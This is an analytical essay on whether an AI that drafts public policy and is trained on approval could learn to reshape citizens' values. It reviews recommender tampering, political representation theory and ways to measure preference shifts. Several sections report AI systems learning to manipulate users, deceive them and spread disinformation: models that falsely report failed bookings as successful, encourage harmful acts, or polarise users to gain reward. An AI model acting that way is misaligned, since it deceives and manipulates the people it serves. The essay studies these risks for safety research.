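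Voters may stop taking a drafter's extreme proposals seriously. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that once people regard a far-right party as normal, moderate voters doubt that it means what it says and punish it less for its extreme positions. Citizens who similarly doubted that the drafter meant the €12 toll wouldn't resent it, but they also wouldn't be relieved to see €4.

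Grillo and Prato's assumptions support the same conclusion. Their citizens predict correctly on average, so if every challenge ended in a retreat, they would expect one, and the leader would only lose support. To stay unpredictable, a drafter would sometimes have to insist on the bad proposal. If it insisted half the time, it would lose two rounds on average for each retreat, and the resulting loss of 90 points instead of 45 would exceed the 50-point gain. Contrast may be harder to unlearn. It depends on where €4 seems to lie among the options, and knowing why someone mentioned €12 doesn't necessarily stop €4 from looking moderate.

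## Whether training would teach a drafter to do this

Even if a drafter would get more approval from a public with different preferences, it will learn to change those preferences only if it happens to try behaviour that changes them and training gives that behaviour enough credit for the drafter to repeat it. Researchers have studied parts of this process in simulated recommenders, on a real video platform and in language models trained on approval.

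### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later. They analysed it with a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables in a problem affect which others. In their diagram, the system observes a record of the user's clicks, S, but not her interests, θ. Two students might click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos.

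A recommendation A can earn reward R in two ways:

A(t) → S(t+1) → R(t)

A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1)

In the top line, the user clicks on an article because it suits her. In the bottom line, the article changes her interests, which affects what she clicks on afterwards. For a drafter, S would be the voting record and θ would be the citizens' values and expectations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by changing θ. The system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' interests. Only a simulation allows that comparison, because nobody can make a real person's interests immune to recommendations.

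In their simulation, each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarised.

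They trained a recommender with Q-learning, counting later clicks almost as heavily as immediate ones, and then ran it 10,000 times on each of five users. With left-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which polarised them. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whom no article could polarise, got centrist articles. The recommender treated partisan users who were absent from its training the same way.

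By rough arithmetic, the tactic gains little. A strong-left user who sees 30 left-wing articles will click on about 12. If 15 right-wing articles raised her click rate on left-wing ones to the 75% limit, she would click on one or two of those 15 and about 11 of the 15 left-wing articles that followed, or roughly 13 in total. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude system, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, scored about as well as the trained one. Yet whenever they retrained the recommender, it learned to polarise people again.

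The experiment shows that a standard learner can find such a tactic where one exists, without anyone telling it to look. It can't show that real readers would react as the polarisation rule assumes, because the researchers wrote that rule themselves. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site had the same limitation. The researchers also made learning easier by choosing a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, unlike the neural-network versions that companies use. A drafter with one vote a year would also need 30 years to complete a single practice session.

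### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence from a real platform. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record messages telling viewers it was time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in her feed.

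The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the chosen group than in the control group during the campaign, and still about 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by 2.2% in the first week and stayed almost 1% higher for the next six weeks. These increases occurred even though an average user gets about 400 videos a day and only 18% of the chosen group had received a reminder.

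Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender updated. Afterwards, the chosen group's feeds contained slightly less news and slightly more games, anime and sport, which tend to interest the same people.

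On this account the algorithm discovered tastes that people already had, so the experiment isn't an example of user tampering. The platform's staff also introduced the change, whereas a tampering system would have to find it itself. But the result shows how a learner can turn one accidental event into a lasting change in what it offers and how people behave. A drafter that happened to propose a car-free Sunday, and won easily, might go on proposing street closures for years, which would be good service if citizens had always wanted them.

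### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few iterations, the model was encouraging users who wanted support for taking drugs or committing violence, and telling others that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else sensible advice. A drafter that publishes one text for everybody couldn't target people like this, but a chatbot that answered questions about the proposal could.

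One test by Williams and colleagues comes close to preference shaping. A simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. Users who went ahead were set up to enjoy it and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. So a language model can learn to change someone's behaviour to get a better rating later, at least over two turns and in a setting the researchers call unrealistic. Training over horizons of up to ten steps didn't significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

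El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated votes instead of ratings. They had two small models write pairs of campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities chose between the statements in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In contests over new candidates, the trained models beat their untrained versions 52% to 55% of the time. The share of statements that contained disinformation, as judged by another AI model, rose from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other, even though the researchers had instructed both to be truthful. Populist language also became more common.

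Each statement went to a vote only once, so the models had no later round to benefit from. The experiment is evidence that training on votes makes what a model writes worse, but it doesn't test whether a model would give up votes now to win more later.

With real users, the changes have been milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. Too much of this training produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation. The model had learned when people give approval, which is still some way short of changing their preferences.

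*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at users' judgment by searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up than average. A model trained on those ratings could therefore earn reward for making people's value judgments for them. The study can't show whether users' values changed, and the researchers note that some people may simply like to defer.

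### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is probably the closest thing to a drafter that anyone has built for real political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts statements on behalf of the group, and the members rank them and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, which the members also rank.

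The system contains two language models. One writes candidate statements (the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of 32). The other, a reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on what that member wrote. The system turns these predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election to choose what the group will see. The researchers trained both models on data from earlier rounds of deliberation. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

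Participants also changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and it grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

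A drafter rewarded for its share of the vote would benefit from this kind of convergence, as the example of the city with rising costs showed. But the Habermas Machine's reward didn't depend on it, because the reward model scored each candidate statement separately, using opinions that people had already written. Their opinions after the discussion didn't affect the score, and a statement didn't score higher if its revision proved popular.

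The convergence therefore seems to be a by-product of good mediation. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that any political slant in the statements explained the shifts, and opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. They measured opinions just after the discussions, so it isn't clear how long the changes last. Still, if a version of the AI mediator were rewarded for later approval, training could build on this existing effect. Some statements would presumably bring people together better than others, and training could favour those.

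### Too few votes to learn from

All these systems learned from thousands of simulated or recorded responses. A national public might vote only a few times a year, and the results would also depend on the economy, the weather and political events such as a minister's resignation. A drafter learning by trial and error might therefore never learn that a message in one proposal had helped the next one.

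The moralising toll message, with its net gain of 5 percentage points over two votes, gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose unrelated events move each result by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). The drafter compares pairs of votes in which the first proposal contains the message with pairs in which both proposals are plain. With n pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their average totals is

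10 × √2 × √(2/n) = 20/√n

The 5-point gain would be twice the standard error only with 64 pairs of each kind. That is 256 votes, which would take 21 years at one vote a month. After a single year, with three pairs of each kind, the comparison would point the wrong way about a third of the time. Having millions of voters doesn't help much, because a scandal affects them all at once. The calculation also assumes the drafter already knows which feature of its text to test.

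This seems to me the most serious weakness in premise 4, and the experiments partly bear it out.

Williams and colleagues had 128,000 different opening prompts to train on, and their models still didn't become significantly more harmful over longer horizons. Han and colleagues, who could draw on Meta's entire user base, warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than heart reactions. But a drafter doesn't have to learn everything from national votes.

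A developer could train a drafter on simulated citizens, who can vote many times in a short period. Koster and colleagues used simulated players in their voting experiment, and El and Zou used simulated voters. There is some evidence that what a model learns this way works on people. El and Zou showed real people product descriptions from trained and untrained versions of one of their sales models, and people preferred the trained version's descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't run the same test for the election statements.

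Simulated people are also getting more realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a model to imitate a particular user, rewarding it when a judge finds its replies hard to tell from what that user could have said. But a model that sounds like a citizen today may not change as she would over ten years of proposals. If the simulated citizens never change, the drafter can't learn to shape them. If they change differently from real people, it may learn tactics that don't work on real people, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender would if right-wing articles didn't polarise left-wing readers. So the evidence suggests that a drafter could learn to win a vote through simulation, but it doesn't show whether the drafter could learn to shape a real public that way.

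The same drafter could also work for many towns at once. If 128 towns each held two votes, the drafter would have its 256 results after two rounds, and national events would largely cancel out in comparisons between towns. None of the studies described here tests this directly, but Meta's chatbot is a partial parallel. Only about 0.1% of its messages receive a heart, but by pooling feedback across users, Han and colleagues built a predictor whose scores closely tracked the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95). Pooling makes up for rare feedback but doesn't reduce delay, since every town still has to wait for its next vote.

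A drafter might also carry over habits from earlier training, which is the possibility with the most evidence. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others, while scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. Earlier training can also make a drafter more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a model on examples of persuasive arguments made it better at changing attitudes, by a moderate 0.30 standard deviations, but that a further stage of training on preferences added nothing.

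Such habits may not keep working over many rounds, however. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found versions that tried to build a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when the conversations ended, and increasingly so. Citizens might likewise tire of a drafter that had picked up a warm, flattering style from chatbot training, even as they came to rely on it. Either way, the drafter would be influencing the public out of habit, without having learned to give up present votes for future ones.

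Finally, a capable model might work out the strategy by reasoning. It could learn that trial periods can win people over by reading about Stockholm, without going through 256 votes. There is little evidence that a model would act on this knowledge. Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, and some of it discussed manipulating users, nearly always supposedly for the user's own good. But the models had already learned the behaviour by trial and error, without any written reasoning, and the researchers think the explanations mostly justified it after the fact. Even a model that understood policy feedback perfectly would have no reason to use the strategy unless its training or instructions made it care about winning the next vote as well as this one.

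## Which changes in a public's values are acceptable

Publics change their minds after hearing arguments, after living under a law, or as new generations replace old ones. Stockholm's public came to like the city's congestion charge, and few people would call that an abuse. A rule against changing anyone's values would apply to schools and election campaigns as well as to manipulative AI. Any objection to a policy-drafting AI that reshapes its public's values must therefore be to certain changes or certain ways of causing them.

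Three cases help to test which changes are acceptable. In the first, a city tries out a toll that most residents oppose, and they come to like it. In the second, the drafter spends years telling people that nobody can expect more than a bus every half hour, the city cuts its service from every ten minutes to every thirty, and people are content. In the third, a country lets same-sex couples marry although most voters oppose it, and ten years later most support it.

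This example ignores how each measure passed the vote and assumes that citizens give whatever they live with a rating from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Rating by the public's earlier values | Rating by its later values |
|---|---|---|
| Free road | 6 | 4 |
| Toll | 4 | 7 |
| Bus every 10 minutes | 7 | 10 |
| Bus every 30 minutes | 3 | 8 |
| Old marriage law | 6 | 2 |
| New marriage law | 3 | 7 |

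The public's rating of what it has rises by one point in every case, from 6 to 7 for the road, 7 to 8 for the buses and 6 to 7 for the marriage law. A drafter rewarded for the average rating gains equally from all three.

### Whose values should count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI system that serves a person whose values can change. The objectives differ in which version of her values is used to evaluate outcomes.

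| Objective | Which values score each round |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has in that round |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with |
| Initial reward | The ones she started with |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has in that round, but the system may not alter how they develop |
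| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, with later rounds left out |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction |

Each of the eight either rewards some influence people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only choice. Four of them match answers people commonly give about politics.

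Scoring the system by people's initial values seems to remove the incentive altogether, since the system gets no credit for satisfying values it has changed. All three changes fail this test, because the earlier public rates each of them below what it had. Giving people this authority over their own future has some merit. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Constitutions similarly bind later majorities.

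The problem is that the system can lock in the values it learns. If it learns Bob's values when he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best strategy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he loses interest. Relearning his values every year may not help, because each year he may ask for more of the same. A drafter trained on public opinion from before the new marriage law would likewise have an incentive to stop the public from coming to accept it.

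Scoring an AI by people's initial values doesn't even reliably preserve those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life if he achieved it. An AI scored by his initial values should push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, if the residents of a seaside town wanted it to become a famous resort, an AI drafting the town's policies could still earn credit for new hotels after the residents had come to hate the crowds.

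The public may also have no definite initial values to use as a standard. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were already weak. Some citizens who hesitated before voting for a toll may like it more simply because they voted for it.

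Later endorsement, the idea behind final reward, gives the opposite results, and all three changes pass. A good argument for it is that people looking back usually know more. Before the trial, Stockholm's residents could only guess what living with the charge would be like.

But a system that can change people can also change how they later judge that change. Under final reward, even a one-round horizon makes converting Bob worthwhile, because only the converted Bob's high score counts. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters them or hides something can score well. A vote on a drafter's proposal works similarly if citizens read the drafter's persuasive text just before voting.

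Final reward favors the half-hour bus service because it compares the later public's rating of that service, 8, with the earlier public's rating of the ten-minute service, 7. A small fix is to have the later public rate both. These people are content with the half-hour service, but they prefer the ten-minute one by 10 to 8. The other two changes still pass this test, since the later public prefers the toll by 7 to 4 and the new marriage law by 7 to 2.

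So it is better to ask people which arrangement they would choose than how satisfied they are. This reveals when a drafter has lowered people's standards without changing their preferences, but not when it has changed the preferences themselves, because the converted Bob would choose the conspiracy material.

### What would have happened anyway

A third answer is to score by the values people would have had without the system. This avoids freezing opinion at its starting point, since it allows for learning, ageing and the arrival of new generations. Let p be the chance that, without the drafter, the public would by now have come to hold its later values. The natural shifts objective weights the two sets of ratings accordingly:

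Old marriage law: 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

New marriage law: 3(1 − p) + 7p = 3 + 4p

The new law scores higher once p exceeds 37.5%, and the toll does once p exceeds 40%. Judging by Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, p might never get that high for a toll. The half-hour bus scores lower than the ten-minute one at every value of p, because both sets of values rate it lower.

That is a more sensible pattern than the other two objectives gave, but the marriage result is uncomfortable. Same-sex couples would have to wait until the majority was likely enough to change its mind without the drafter's help. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that a system with this objective would not help people improve faster than they would alone. The objective also allows some harmful influence, since the reluctant poet's ambition would have lasted if nobody had intervened, and the system would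 still push him into poetry. The changes it treats as "natural" may themselves come from advertisers, party propaganda or other AI systems. Estimating p is also difficult.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between these answers. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A strategy π has it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where π_noop is the strategy of doing nothing, θ is any set of values the person could come to have, and EU_θ is the total score she would expect by those values. Among the strategies that pass, the system must pick one that nobody could improve on by one set of values without making it worse by another. The other seven objectives can all leave some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed. ParetoUD can't.

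The toll, the bus cut and the marriage law also fail this standard, because the earlier public rates each below what it had. A drafter could sometimes meet the standard with a better proposal. If the toll paid for free buses, the sceptical earlier public might rate the package at 6.5, above the 6 it gives the free road, and the later public might rate it at 8. The change would then pass by both sets of values.

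Often no such package exists, and only inaction passes. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy material and the converted Bob would want some, so every strategy other than inaction is worse than inaction to at least one of them. The condition also gets harder to meet as the system becomes more persuasive, because it covers every set of values the system *could* produce. If a drafter could make people hate buses, it would also need the approval of that hypothetical bus-hating public.

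Carroll and colleagues treat the absence of any unambiguously good action as a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a recommender, but inaction isn't neutral in politics. A city that switches off its AI drafter still has to have some marriage law, and in the marriage case, inaction means that some people remain unable to marry.

None of the remaining objectives solves the problem easily. Real-time reward created the incentive to convert Bob. Constraining it so that values develop exactly as they would have anyway usually leaves inaction as the only option, and myopic reward still favours influence that raises reward immediately, as clickbait does. Privileged reward is probably closest to how people defend the marriage law. They argue that same-sex couples were entitled to marry whatever the majority felt, not that the majority later came to like the law.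 If so, the public's overall rating was never the right test for this case, but somebody still has to decide which standards to privilege, and an approval reward can't be used to make that decision.

### Judging how a change comes about

The ratings don't cover how people got from one set of values to another, so we can't use them to distinguish the toll from Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can also rate the transition itself. Someone could then object to being tricked into a view, even if she would be happy to hold it afterward.

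Kanwal and Tran try to list the conditions that make a change in people's values acceptable. They think the change should be coherent, rest on good evidence and hold up when the person reflects on it, within limits that protect people from manipulation. The process should also leave people more able to act for themselves. The bus case does poorly on the evidence condition, since the city could have run more buses. Stockholm's trial does better because residents could see the traffic for themselves.

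Kanwal and Tran don't object to all deliberate shaping of preferences. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. Democracies teach children tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars who don't take existing preferences at face value where people have had unequal chances to form them. This matters for the marriage case, because a minority that has learned to ask for little may rate the old law higher than it deserves.

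These conditions concern the right thing, though they are harder to turn into a score than any of the eight objectives. "Coherent" is a particularly weak condition, since a conspiracy theorist's views can be very coherent.

### Representatives shape voters too

Elected politicians have long been in roughly the drafter's position. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, distinguished "promissory" representation, in which voters judge politicians by their campaign promises, from several other kinds. One of these is "anticipatory" representation, in which politicians act on what they think voters will reward at the next election (*Political Representation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

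An anticipatory representative has to please voters as they will be at the next election, so she has a reason to influence what they will want by then. She might educate or manipulate them, and winning would reward her for either. An AI drafter trained on the public's later approval is an anticipatory representative in this sense.

Anticipatory representation has advantages. A politician could have defended Stockholm's trial by caring about opinion two years later, but not by following only the opinion of the day. Looking ahead also gives politicians a reason to find out how a policy will work. Mansbridge argues that anticipatory representation, which fails the tests that suit campaign promises, should instead be judged by how well the political system as a whole deliberates.

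In later work, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge wrote about a kind of accountability in which representatives and constituents question each other and explore whether they still agree. A yes-or-no vote on a finished text allows very little of this exchange. Adding a chatbot to answer citizens' questions would help, but it could also be the drafter's most effective means of persuading them.

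Lisa Disch, a political theorist, goes further and doubts that politicians could ever simply respond to what people already want. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes how scholars of public opinion expect governments to respond to citizens' preferences, but also find that those preferences depend on context, including how politicians present the issue. Disch faults the scholars' expectations, while many of them conclude that citizens aren't competent. She argues that representing people helps to form the groups and interests that are represented, and that this is a normal part of democracy.

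Democracy Paradox's interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) explains that people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative. A representative under complete control is only a delegate, while a creative one may bring out wishes that people didn't know they had. The campaign for same-sex marriage is a good example, since it turned a demand that few people were making into one that many came to share.

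The natural shifts objective requires only an estimate of what the public would want without *this drafter*. Parties, unions and newspapers would still shape the public's views in that comparison, and their influence counts as part of the background. The objective can therefore be defined even if Disch is right that there is no such thing as what the public would want if nobody had shaped it.

The philosopher Thomas Fossen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, gives a different reply. He separates acting for people, as an elected member does, from portraying them as something, as a picture does. A union leader who describes her members as "the people who keep this city running" may change how they see themselves. But the members existed before she described them, they can tell her the description is wrong, and she still has a duty to act for them. So one can accept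 that representatives help to form people's interests without letting them do so however they like.

Disch doesn't give them one either. She judges legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, roughly how far the political system encourages people to question how others represent them. Stockholm did well by that measure because it had hostile newspapers, opposition parties and a referendum. The bus case does badly if the drafter's text is the only account of what the city can afford. The marriage law is acceptable so long as opponents remain free to argue for repeal. This seems to me the most usable of the political theorists' answers, partly because it doesn't require anyone to know the public's true values.

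If an AI can change what the public objects to, it is also harder to treat a lack of objections as reassuring. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book shaped most later work on political representation, wrote that a representative should act so that the person represented "does not object to what is done in his name". A lack of objections is good evidence about a representative's work when she can't change what people object to, but it may only be evidence of her influence when she can.

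### Whether a veto still gives control

Citizens who have come to want whatever the drafter proposes still have their veto and could use it. Whether they have as much control as before depends on what control is, and philosophers have debated a closely related question about freedom.

If being free meant that nothing stops you from doing what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Isaiah Berlin thought this was absurd. *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (Dowding and van Hees, 2007) explains that recent theorists of what Berlin called negative freedom avoid the problem by leaving people's desires out of the definition. On their view, your freedom depends on which options are open to you, including those you don't want.

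Philip Pettit agrees that people can't become free by adapting their wants, but he thinks freedom requires more than having options open. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, discusses Pettit's case of the "lucky slave", whose kindly master leaves him alone. Pettit considers the slave unfree, even though nobody interferes with him, because his choices depend on the master's goodwill.

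Both arguments apply to the veto. In the setter model, if rejecting a proposal leaves the road free, shifting a citizen's ideal toll from €4 to €6 raises the most she will accept from €8 to €12. She still has the same right to say no, and by Berlin's reasoning her satisfaction with a €10 toll doesn't show that she has gained power over the result. Pettit's argument adds that a veto gives people control only if wanting something different would have changed the outcome. If they did want something different, an effective enough drafter would soon change what they wanted.

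The best reply is that this argument would discredit almost everyone's preferences, since hardly anyone's wants are independent of what the world has offered them. A public that came to like a toll after trying it hasn't resigned itself to anything. Unlike the prisoner, who adapts because the door is locked, Stockholm's voters could have ended the charge in the referendum and chose to keep it. The argument does have force against the bus cut, where people lowered their standards because they thought nothing better was available.

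Dowding and van Hees argue that defining freedom without any reference to desires also has counterintuitive results. For instance, it becomes hard to explain why closing the only newspaper restricts people more than closing a path that nobody uses. If desires matter at all when we judge how free people are, then some changes in their desires will matter too, and we still have to ask which changes are acceptable.

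### Means and motive

Much of what people dislike about preference shaping is the method. Lying is the clearest example, and a drafter that misstates what a city can afford does wrong whatever its reasons. Other methods, such as covert hints, contain no false statements but work without giving people anything to think about. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the drafter announced it. Covert hints would presumably fail, while a trial period easily passes because everyone knows it is meant to let people find out what they think.

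But this objection should not rule out every change that comes from habit. Better information about congestion had little to do with Stockholm's change of mind, and acceptance of same-sex marriage may also have grown partly because people got used to it. If every influence that bypasses reasons were wrong, nearly all law would be suspect, and so would moral education as Aristotle described it. A more reasonable test is whether people could look back at how they came to a view, learn what they had missed, and still hold it.

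One can still object to an AI's motive when its means are acceptable. "Motive" here means only why training produced the behaviour. Suppose two AI drafters publish the same accurate leaflet about traffic deaths, one because the facts bear on the vote and the other because similar leaflets raised approval in earlier rounds. Readers learn the same facts either way, so it is hard to say that the second drafter has wronged them.

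The difference appears over many rounds. If a misleading leaflet would win more approval next year, the second drafter has a reason to publish it, so its honesty depends on honesty continuing to win approval. Training language models to persuade has in fact made them less accurate. The second drafter would also favour policies that people get used to over policies that do them more good but stay unpopular.

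Politicians also want approval, and democracy works by putting this ambition to use. But politicians face rivals who gain by exposing them, and many care about something besides winning. Campaigners for same-sex marriage kept trying to change people's minds during years when the cause lost votes. An AI drafter trained only on approval would have dropped the subject, unless its training counted rewards far enough into the future.

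## Measuring how far a drafter has moved the public

Suppose support for road charges in a city rises from 40% to 60% over ten years with an AI drafter. In that time, fuel prices double, a tram line opens and many young people reach voting age. The drafter's effect is the difference between 60% and the baseline, which is what support would have been without it. Nobody can observe that baseline, because a country governed with one drafter has no comparable group living without it.

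### A model of how preferences change

In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would change its users before its release. They learned the rules of preference change from records of what users saw and chose, whereas earlier simulations, such as Krueger and colleagues' news site, used rules that the researchers wrote themselves.

Researchers trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. Since preferences can't be observed directly, they predicted her next choice by combining each estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose, then adjusted the network until its predictions fitted the records. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user, drew her choice from the network's prediction, added the items and the choice to her history, and repeated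 the process. They could also estimate a user's original preferences from her later choices and simulate how she would have developed under a different system, which matters because earlier recommenders may already have changed her.

The paper uses two "safe" baselines, the user's initial preferences and her natural preference shifts, meaning how her preferences would develop if a recommender picked items at random. Random recommendations are a practical substitute for the ideal case, in which a person could see all the available content and choose freely. "Safe" means only that changes close to these baselines are unlikely to be very harmful, not that either baseline should determine what people come to want.

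The distance between a user's preferences and a baseline is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where xₜ is the item she chose in step t, uₜ is her preferences at that point, and uₜ(safe) is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The product x · u is her engagement, or how much she values the item. The formula therefore rates the same items twice and takes the difference. In the earlier example, the later public rated the half-hour bus service 8 and the earlier public rated it 3, so the distance is 5. For the toll it is 7 − 4 = 3, and for the new marriage law it is 7 − 3 = 4. These figures measure how far the public moved, and they don't separate good changes from bad ones.

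To discourage large shifts, Carroll and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each distance from the recommender's reward. After rearrangement, the objective in each step is

E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · uₜ(random))]

where u₀ is the user's initial preferences and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. The recommender then does best with items that the user values now and would also have valued under both baselines. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

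The simulated users' preferences were points on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Their choices became less random near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. Long-horizon training moved them towards 270° instead, and myopic training did the same to a lesser degree.

| Training | Engagement | Same items rated by initial preferences | Same items rated by natural preferences | Combined score |
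|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but with items that users would have valued at about zero under their original preferences. The penalty largely reversed this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The combined score is biased towards the penalised system, because that system was trained to raise the same equally weighted sum. The score is therefore evidence that training can achieve this objective, but not that the objective is a good one.

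The researchers trained the recommenders in the table with the true rules for how users' preferences change, which no real company would know. When they trained with a learned model of those rules instead, the penalised system still did better under the true rules, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 without the penalty.

The learned model was less reliable for measuring how far preferences had moved. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, the true distance from natural preferences was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09), but the model estimated it at 3.53, less than half. A city with a similar model might correctly identify which of two drafters moved the public more and still badly underestimate how far each had moved it.

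All of this happened in simulation, with users whose preferences the researchers had designed so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. The natural drift towards 80° was also part of that design. The training records came largely from recommenders that behaved almost at random, and no city has comparable records of how its citizens' preferences change under randomly chosen laws.

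More recent simulators are richer but have a similar weakness. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a learned simulator that its developers tested by changing five-star ratings in users' histories to one star. The simulated users' later reactions changed accordingly. The check is useful, but real people might have reacted differently, and the paper describes the simulator as a proxy for human behaviour rather than an "oracle".

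### Which baseline to use

A poorly chosen baseline can do harm if a drafter's reward depends on it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* by comparing three baselines for learners that moved around small grids and were penalized for side effects.

An AI agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. Scoring a drafter by the public's initial values gives it the same incentive to block change.

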